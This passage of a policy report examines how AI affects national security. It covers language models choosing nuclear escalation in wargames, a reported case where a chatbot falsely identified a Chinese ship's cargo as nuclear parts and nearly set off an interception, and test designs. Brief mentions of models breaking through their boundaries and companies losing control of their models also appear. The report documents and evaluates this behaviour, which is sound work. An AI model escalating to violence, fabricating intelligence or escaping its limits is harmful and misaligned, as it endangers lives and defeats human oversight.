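| Escalation | Similar to the experts on about half of 21 actions, more aggressive on some others | Each model crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64 to 86 percent of its games | Nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, nuclear use in under 2 percent |

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human experts did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the models did. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's instructions to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though the instructions included avoiding escalation. These models are long out of date, so the study is now more useful for its design than for its results.

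Payne's results are more alarming, but the sample is small. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 12 times, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.2 nine. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one.

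The accident rule also affects how to interpret the models' forecasts. Just before one of those two strikes, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, yet predicted only a nuclear threat. That forecast was about right, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne, however, treats the forecast as a disastrous misjudgement.

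Two other findings are harder to dismiss. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of other differences between the scenarios.

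Jensen and colleagues show how unstable such choices are. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek that figure was 42 percent. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but differences between languages are harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play the same game in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

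The format of the test may matter most of all. GPT-5.2 took part in both recent studies. When Jensen and colleagues asked it single questions, it chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, so a 2 percent chance on each turn would have led to a nuclear strike in about a fifth of them. GPT-5.2 crossed that threshold in all eight. Accidents may explain part of the gap, but the model evidently behaves differently in a long contest with a winner and a loser than in a questionnaire, so neither figure is its general escalation rate.

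### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways in which AI could influence a decision to go to war. An automated defence could start a conflict by itself, or a decision-support system could supply predictions and recommendations to people who then decide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, so AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions in the second way. Most of the wargames test neither, because the model acts as the leader.

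An adviser can ask for more information, attach conditions or admit that it does not know. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with the extra option "None of the above". On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. Fictional settings also change behaviour. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A deployed system also differs from a tested one in its instructions, documents and tools, and often uses a newer model.

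The results of AI advice depend as much on the people who receive it as on the model. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. He expects users to trust a new system too much at first and stop looking for its errors, which is known as automation bias. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. A test of the system alone would have recorded its error but not that the officer caught it.

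A stronger test would randomly assign experienced staffs to work through a crisis with or without the advisory system they would really use. Some of the reports they receive should be false, and judges who do not know which teams had AI should score their decisions. The testers should also vary the deadline and the language and repeat the same case, since all of these have changed models' answers. To give at least part of the test a right answer, they could base some cases on real crises whose facts came out later, changing names and details so that the model does not recognise them.

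Only such a trial would show whether a model's advice improves armed forces' decisions, though a contract may limit how they use it. The trial would have to be large. If 30 percent of unaided teams and 45 percent of teams using the system recommended force, researchers would need about 163 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. Several allied staff colleges could run the trial together, with the laboratory supplying the model and logging its advice to each team.

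### The Chinese ship

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept on 28 September 2026, says that a language model almost misled the United States into starting a war with China. The article relies on a CNN investigation from ten days earlier, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), so it does not independently confirm CNN's account.

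CNN reported that during the war with Iran in the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, they examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

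All the sources are anonymous, and they support different parts of the story. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying information came from, did not respond to CNN. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not respond either.

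The planned interception therefore has several sources but no official confirmation. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The claim about war is much weaker because it rests on one person's opinion. Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to fight back and both sides to keep escalating to nuclear war, and one source's remark does not show how likely that was.

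The wargame studies would not have caught this error, because a wargame's designers tell the model what is on the ship and ask it what to do. Here the chatbot got the cargo wrong, and people planned the response. A laboratory could test for such mistakes by giving models manifests for ships whose cargo is known, including harmless goods with suspicious names, and counting the false accusations.

As with the classifier for nuclear conversations, false alarms would far outnumber true detections even at a low error rate. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, a system that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for every ship that does. Commanders need to know this before they send a boarding party. They also need to know when AI has written a report, because the standard format can hide how uncertain the original finding was. Officials told CNN that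 the government has no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

Distrust is also dangerous. In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said that hostile users of simple AI tools were making military and civilian leaders doubt digital information (Defense One, 2026). An officer who learned from the ship incident to reject AI-assisted reports might reject a true one next time. A good test should therefore count the correct warnings that officers ignore as well as the false ones they believe.

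### Social secrets and technological secrets

The ship's manifest was what Pruet and colleagues call a social secret, a fact about what particular people have done. Another example is what ministers said in private about a war plan. Social secrets last as long as security holds and people remain hard to predict. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick in weapons physics, and anyone clever enough can discover them without a spy or a leak.

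Social secrets are vulnerable because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an anonymous writer in an armed force of one million people mentions their branch (shared by one member in five), rank (one in 10), base (one in 100), birth month (one in 12) and hobby (one in 50). If these facts are independent, the expected number of other people who match all five is about 1,000,000 / (5 × 10 × 100 × 12 × 50), or 0.33, so the writer is probably the only match.

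Experiments with real data support this. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), which Pruet and colleagues cite, de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. The identifying information was already in the data, and neither team needed a language model to find it. A language model could make such information much easier to extract from millions of posts and photographs.

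Predicting what people will decide is harder than finding out who they are. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. But choosing between two gambles in a laboratory is very different from a cabinet's debate about war, and intelligence services care more about a few unusual people than about the average participant.

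A bolder claim comes from the contractor Rhombus Power, which reportedly used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 percent certainty (Fortune, 2024). A buyer can learn little about the method from a single correct forecast. If the company made ten forecasts at 80 percent certainty, about two should have been wrong, and the buyer would want to see all ten.

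The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese firm MizarVision says it located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran and exposed the refuelling patterns of carrier groups. The firm does not disclose its data sources. Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces this way because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". The US Navy could check MizarVision's claim by picking days at random, comparing the firm's published positions with its own logs and counting the misses and false sightings. It could then vary its patterns or plant false ones, and run the comparison again.

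### A safe test with old secrets

A laboratory should not find out how well its model uncovers secrets by pointing it at current ones. A safer test uses secrets that a government is about to release anyway:

1. Officials choose files due for declassification on harmless subjects, such as old trade talks, and write questions that the files answer.
2. The laboratory gives the model only public material from before the release date and removes any leaks. The model's training must also have ended before that date, since otherwise it might simply remember the answer.
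3. The model gives a probability for each possible answer, and a third party stores these where nobody can change them.
4. The government releases the files, and independent judges score the answers. They also score human analysts who had the same material and the same amount of time.

The scoring should penalise confident mistakes. The Brier score does this by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A model that gives a statement a probability of 80 percent scores 0.04 if it was true and 0.64 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The questions should include plausible events that never happened, because otherwise a model that always gives secret programmes a high probability would score well.

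The test is biased because governments release the files they consider least harmful, and these may be easier or harder to infer than the ones they keep secret. Pruet and colleagues add that testing only existing models gives little warning. Laboratories could partly fix this by running the same kind of test on successive models, including unreleased ones, and with increasing computing power. Officials could then see how fast the scores were improving and estimate how long a secret would last.

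Small changes in the annual risk of discovery matter a great deal for long-lived secrets. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years. If the chance that somebody infers a secret is 0.5 percent a year, the secret has a 78 percent chance of surviving for 50 years. If AI raises the annual risk to 2 percent, the chance of survival falls to 36 percent. An agency that learned of the higher risk early could stop relying on the secret, which is usually easier than trying to protect it for longer.

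### Britain's secret cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient publishes the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the two primes. The method is secure because recovering the primes from their product is extremely hard, even though multiplying them is easy.

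GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ's security had apparently worked perfectly, but it protected the discovery for only a few years because outsiders could work out the same mathematics themselves.

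The Americans could also check that their method worked without knowing that GCHQ existed. Anyone who rediscovers an algorithm can prove that it works, whereas confirming a guess about what a cabinet decided takes a source inside the room. AI is therefore especially well suited to uncovering technological secrets in mathematics, and AI systems confirmed this in 2026 by finding cryptographic weaknesses. Secrets about materials or weapons physics are somewhat safer, because guesses about them take longer to check.

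The GCHQ case would make a good retrospective test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970 and ask it whether two strangers can communicate secretly without sharing a key. Success would be striking, but failure would mean much less, because far less text survives from before 1970 than a modern model trains on, so the model would be weak in general. A better test might use recent discoveries that a company or government has kept private and is willing to reveal afterwards.

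Nobody should publish a similar test for nuclear weapons design, which the United States keeps secret indefinitely. A laboratory can instead measure how quickly its models rediscover harmless secrets that are about as hard to work out, and leave dangerous secrets to the National Nuclear Security Administration's classified tests.

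## Getting the findings to the people who decide

A laboratory that has measured how well its model plans, or how quickly it uncovers secrets, still has to get the result to an official who can use it before it goes out of date. If a finding stays accurate for six months, and security review and scheduling take four, the official has two months to act on it.

### Six channels

| Channel | Audience | Timing | Detail | Main weakness |
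|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Usually on release day | Many test results, but few facts that competitors could copy | Late, and written mainly to show whether the release is safe |
| Testing before release | A few government testers | Days or weeks before release | Direct measurements, sometimes with safeguards removed | Results may never leave the testing agency |
| Classified briefing | Ministers, commanders, some legislators | Whenever someone arranges it | Can combine company results with government secrets | Short, and hard for the audience to check |
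| Cleared company staff | The planners and analysts they work with | Continuous | Can answer follow-up questions | Few people have both the clearance and the knowledge |
| Joint exercise | Commanders and their staffs | Occasional | Shows how people and the model perform together | Expensive, and the result depends on the scenario |
| Hands-on access | Anyone with an approved account | Any time after the model is installed | First-hand experience of successes and failures | A few striking examples can mislead, and the model is today's |

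System cards reach the most people, but a navy planning for 2040 learns little from them. Testing before release gives better evidence, but to far fewer people. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. Experts from across government gave feedback through a task force.

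Hands-on access is expanding too. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June, President Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals. He also asked the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, to work with willing companies. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, this could include joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Such exercises would help protect the models, but a navy that wants to know whether its staff plan better with a model would have to arrange a different kind of exercise.

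### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It sets up the following procedure:

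1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting White House officials and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
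4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Companies can decline to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss important models if major developers stay away, the definition is too narrow or 30 days is too short. It adds that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies deciding whether to volunteer therefore know that the government can also compel them to act.

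The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on the benchmark and the voluntary framework. White House offices advise and coordinate. The order gives CAISI no role of its own and mentions only its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a body to consult. In May, CAISI had called itself industry's main point of contact for testing. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to keep the evaluation work, according to Horizon.

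Outsiders know little about how the scheme is working. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

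CAISI has meanwhile become weaker and less open. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre lost two directors in a few months, stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head in November. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

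The centre still helps to develop tests. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it produced with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

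The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, which is its most important limit for defence planners. A company with good evidence that AI was about to speed up submarine detection fivefold would have no equivalent procedure for telling the Navy.

### What the Federation of American Scientists objects to

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticises the order on two main grounds. First, the NSA both helps to write the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes such as delaying a harmless model or letting a dangerous one through. Second, the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and the government could give it to well-connected firms instead of those that most need it.

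Liu adds that companies have less reason to volunteer if they cannot see the tests or check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way. The complaint is fair, but there is good reason to keep test questions private. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores less informative. Cleared outside reviewers could check that the NSA applied a test consistently without revealing the questions.

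### Belief, information and action

Better channels will achieve little if officials do not act on what they hear. One of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed blamed inaction on a "visceral belief gap" rather than a shortage of information. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) offers some evidence from a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

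They answered more than 70 questions on risks and timelines, warfare, policy and particular fields such as nuclear weapons. The results include:

- 63 percent expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, by 2032.
- The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.
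- 72 percent put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security.
- 54 percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.
- 96 percent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The shortfalls in defence that they named most often were speed of response (59 percent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and companies (38 percent).

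Among respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk exceeds their limit, which slightly overstates the result because the 61 percent includes people whose estimate equaled their limit.

These respondents evidently believe that AI matters. In the foreword, Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, see a gap between judgment and action rather than a gap in belief. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." However, more than 93 percent of the sample had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The expert who spoke of a belief gap may have been thinking of admirals and ministers who rarely deal with AI, and we can learn little about them from the survey. Giving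 a forecast for 2032 in a survey is also easier than cancelling a ship because of that forecast.

Some questions still lack enough information. A range from 15 to 75 percent is very wide for people who work in the field. When asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation. Laboratories could reduce that uncertainty with tests. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the survey's key findings is that the government cannot verify the laboratories' claims. Opinions may also have changed since July. The lead author noted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models all happened after the survey closed.

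More measurements would probably help most where practitioners disagree this widely. Practitioners who already agree are more likely to need money, authority and a deadline. An armed service could test the belief gap by giving a random half of its senior officers a day with a model and the other half a written briefing, then comparing the two groups' budget requests a year later.

### What a usable finding contains

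Decision-makers can act on a finding more easily if the laboratory states the claim, the test conditions, its confidence, what would change the finding, how long it should stay true and which decision it bears on. The example below is invented and concerns the submarine decision, where the threshold was a fivefold speed-up in research (*k* = 5).

| Part | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M makes the development of sonar software about 2.5 times as fast, and undersea sensing research as a whole about 1.3 times as fast. |
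| Test conditions | 40 engineers worked for six weeks, half of them with the model, chosen at random. They used old recordings and did no sea trials. |
| Confidence | The 95 percent range for software is 1.8 to 3.4. Confidence in the figure for all research is only moderate, because it assumes that software is 40 percent of the work. |
| What would change it | Evidence that AI also reduces the number of prototypes or sea trials, or that software is at least 80 percent of the work. |
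| Shelf life | Six months, or until a new model does clearly better on the same tasks. |
| Decision | Whether to commit money to a second deterrent force by 2030, given the Navy's threshold of *k* = 5. |

The bottleneck formula gives the speedup for all research as 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2.5), or about 1.3. Even if the model wrote the software instantly, the speedup would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The Navy therefore does not need a more precise measurement of the software gain. It should check whether software makes up 40 percent of the work, and whether a rival's engineers divide their work the same way. Someone who heard only that AI helps engineers write sonar software 2.5 times as fast might worry far more than the evidence justifies.

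The last row names the decision without recommending an answer, and the threshold in it comes from the Navy.

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. A laboratory that writes for the same readers should follow the same conventions.

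A minister may read only the claim and the decision, so these should fit on one page, with the methods in an annex for technical staff. Any secret figures can go in a separate annex so that people without clearances can use the rest. However short the first page is, it should include any conditions on the claim. In the incident with the Chinese ship, officers nearly acted on a report whose standard format hid where the finding had come from.

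### Legal barriers and missing staff

Classification can keep a finding from the people who understand it best. The engineers who built a model often lack clearances, and agencies share their assessments under the executive order only "as appropriate". A company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which abilities were responsible. A result can also become secret when someone combines it with other facts. For example, the speed of a sonar program may be harmless until a naval officer combines it with the noise level of a particular submarine.

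Companies have their own secrets to protect. The order offers confidentiality and protection for intellectual property, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. These protections reassure companies but also make officials cautious about passing a finding on to an ally or another developer. The Congressional Research Service adds that if federal systems hold sensitive details about many models, those systems become an attractive target.

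Antitrust law creates a different problem because it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Each company can safely report its own results to the government, but if several laboratories compared their unreleased models, costs and release dates, a court might conclude that they were coordinating. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but findings about military planning or new materials would mostly fall outside it. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It would be simpler for each laboratory to send its estimate of *k* to a government office, which would tell the others only the range of estimates.

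The government also has too few people who can understand the results. Horizon, which places technical experts in government and so has an interest in the shortage, reports that CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year. The president's June memorandum calls for a reserve of vetted outside experts for agencies to call on. Without such people, agencies may have to rely on the company that answers their questions to decide what those questions should be.

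### Intermediaries and mandatory disclosure

Liu's memo proposes using federally funded research and development centres as intermediaries between the companies and the NSA. These non-profit institutions work mainly for government sponsors and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres would run the classified tests and report whether a model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or cannot be placed on either side. The NSA director would still decide, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

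The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, compared with CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. It expects 20 to 30 full-time staff to carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or roughly one person-year each. Finishing an evaluation within 30 days would require about 12 people working full time. The team could handle two at once, but three companies submitting models in the same month would probably overwhelm it.

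The centres would not depend on AI companies for money, but they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to resist a company than to contradict their sponsor. Liu concedes that they are not perfectly insulated, and an occasional review by experts chosen by Congress would help.

An intermediary cannot test a model that a company does not share. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, and mentions a bill that would require it for certain models. A requirement would make the evidence more complete, because companies with embarrassing results are the least likely to volunteer them. But if the law only required companies to report what they found, they might look less hard, so it would work better if it also specified which tests to run.

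For now the administration relies on companies' promises. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, and that their board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027. The audits should show whether a company controls its models, but they are not designed to inform a defence ministry about what those models mean for its forces.

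### Legislators and oversight bodies

Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to report the test results to Congress. In August legislators began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. They have few experts of their own because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

That month OpenAI promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products over the following year. It will also help them try out tools for examining the records behind a government decision that involved AI, including officials' prompts, the model's answers and the other software the model used. The oversight bodies will keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible".

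With such records, an inspector looking into the Chinese ship incident could see which documents the analyst gave the chatbot and where the false claim about nuclear parts first appeared. But $5 million divided among 20 oversight bodies comes to only $250,000 each, enough for roughly one experienced engineer for a year, and part of it is in credits that only OpenAI will accept. The programme also concentrates on how governments use AI now, so a committee deciding whether to fund a second deterrent force would have to look elsewhere for the evidence it needs about how AI will affect sensing research.

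### Allied governments

Britain has a strong testing body of its own, the AI Security Institute. Its budget is around $80 million, about eight times what the United States spends on CAISI. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. Such testing gives an ally its own evidence, but the ally still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

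That access is not guaranteed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. Export rules can also cover technical data, so an American company may need a licence before it explains a result to a foreign official. The president's June memorandum calls for a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI, but not on the abilities of American models. Allies that plan to fight together should agree in advance which findings they will exchange, because findings are useful only briefly and negotiating during a crisis would use up much of that time.

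Every additional tester also adds some risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite cases from the summer of 2026 in which models broke through their boundaries, including one described in a security incident report from the British institute itself.

### Rival states

Sharing facts with a rival can prevent a war or help the rival win one. Evidence that AI is progressing gradually could make a weaker country less likely to attack, but it might also show that country's scientists which methods work. Even a negative result can save them years of work on an idea that fails.

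Facts about how models fail are often better to share than facts about how they succeed. In the nuclear field, the survey's respondents feared accidents more than deliberate attacks. If a type of model tends to mistake radar noise for incoming missiles, both sides are safer when both know it. But a rival could exploit the flaw by producing that noise on purpose, so a government should usually fix its own system before sharing the details.

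The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents, according to *Trump, US Tech Giants Sign Pact to Stop AI from Going Rogue*, an article in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. A hotline can help officials explain an accident, but it cannot convince a rival that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a government would make that claim whether or not it was true. China cannot check such a claim if the American benchmark behind it is classified.

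The two countries could instead agree on a test, run it on their own models and exchange the results at the same time. Each could still test a weak model and hide a stronger one, so they would also need some way to inspect the models tested. Even then, they might interpret the same results differently, as the delegations in Geneva did. A laboratory could help design the test, but its government should decide whether to share the results, because the government has to judge whether the reassurance is worth the lost advantage.

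## Reporting a dangerous discovery: the cryptography disclosures of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used encryption and had to decide whom to tell. Anyone who learns how to exploit such a weakness can do so, and the people at risk may need years to replace their systems.

Two separate sets of findings came out in the same week and are easy to confuse. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind the newest encryption standards. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The details of those weaknesses remain secret.

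| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two new post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now, but not the post-quantum standards |
| What outsiders can read | The papers and proofs | General statements, with no method and no list of affected systems |
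| Who has assessed them | A panel of 21 cryptographers, and anyone else who wishes to | US agencies together with technology companies; British officials call the discovery valid |
| Danger today | None in practice | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to the agencies |

Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break RSA (the method based on multiplying large primes) and elliptic-curve methods. In 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published replacements. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two methods efficient but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

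### An easier case in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two smaller results. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company had outside academics check the work, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's designers. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day.

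This went smoothly because no deployed system depended on HAWK and a small group could retire it. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

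### How the lattice papers came out

Anthropic sent its lattice findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also gave drafts to the US government. The findings did not stay secret for long. The timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* starts on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back "bombshells". On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis soon explained that it was not an announcement.

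The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who claimed to know about the main paper, posted a hash of its title. The hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, hid the title but let anyone test guesses against it, and by the next morning somebody had guessed correctly.

Anthropic released the papers that evening. The main result is a quantum algorithm that beats earlier ones on certain structured-lattice problems, but only at sizes much larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in use, it is slower than known attacks. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the lowest security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured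 ones.

CIRG published its assessment at the same time. Its 21 members come from universities and companies but serve in a personal capacity. They advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, since far smaller quantum computers would break the older methods. They also recommended using the highest security level available, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. They expect researchers to improve the attack. Some members have a stake in the assessment's conclusions. For example, IBM, where Lyubashevsky works, developed the algorithms behind both standards. But any cryptographer can check the members' reasoning against the papers.

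The manner of release drew more criticism than the mathematics. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the disclosure.

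Anthropic could have calmed some of the fear on 29 November by stating in one sentence that its forthcoming lattice results did not endanger any deployed system. It could not honestly have reassured people about encryption in general, because by then it had also found the undisclosed weaknesses. After the papers appeared, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) described fears that AI companies were withholding a massive finding as unfounded, a judgment that looked premature two days later.

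### The undisclosed weaknesses

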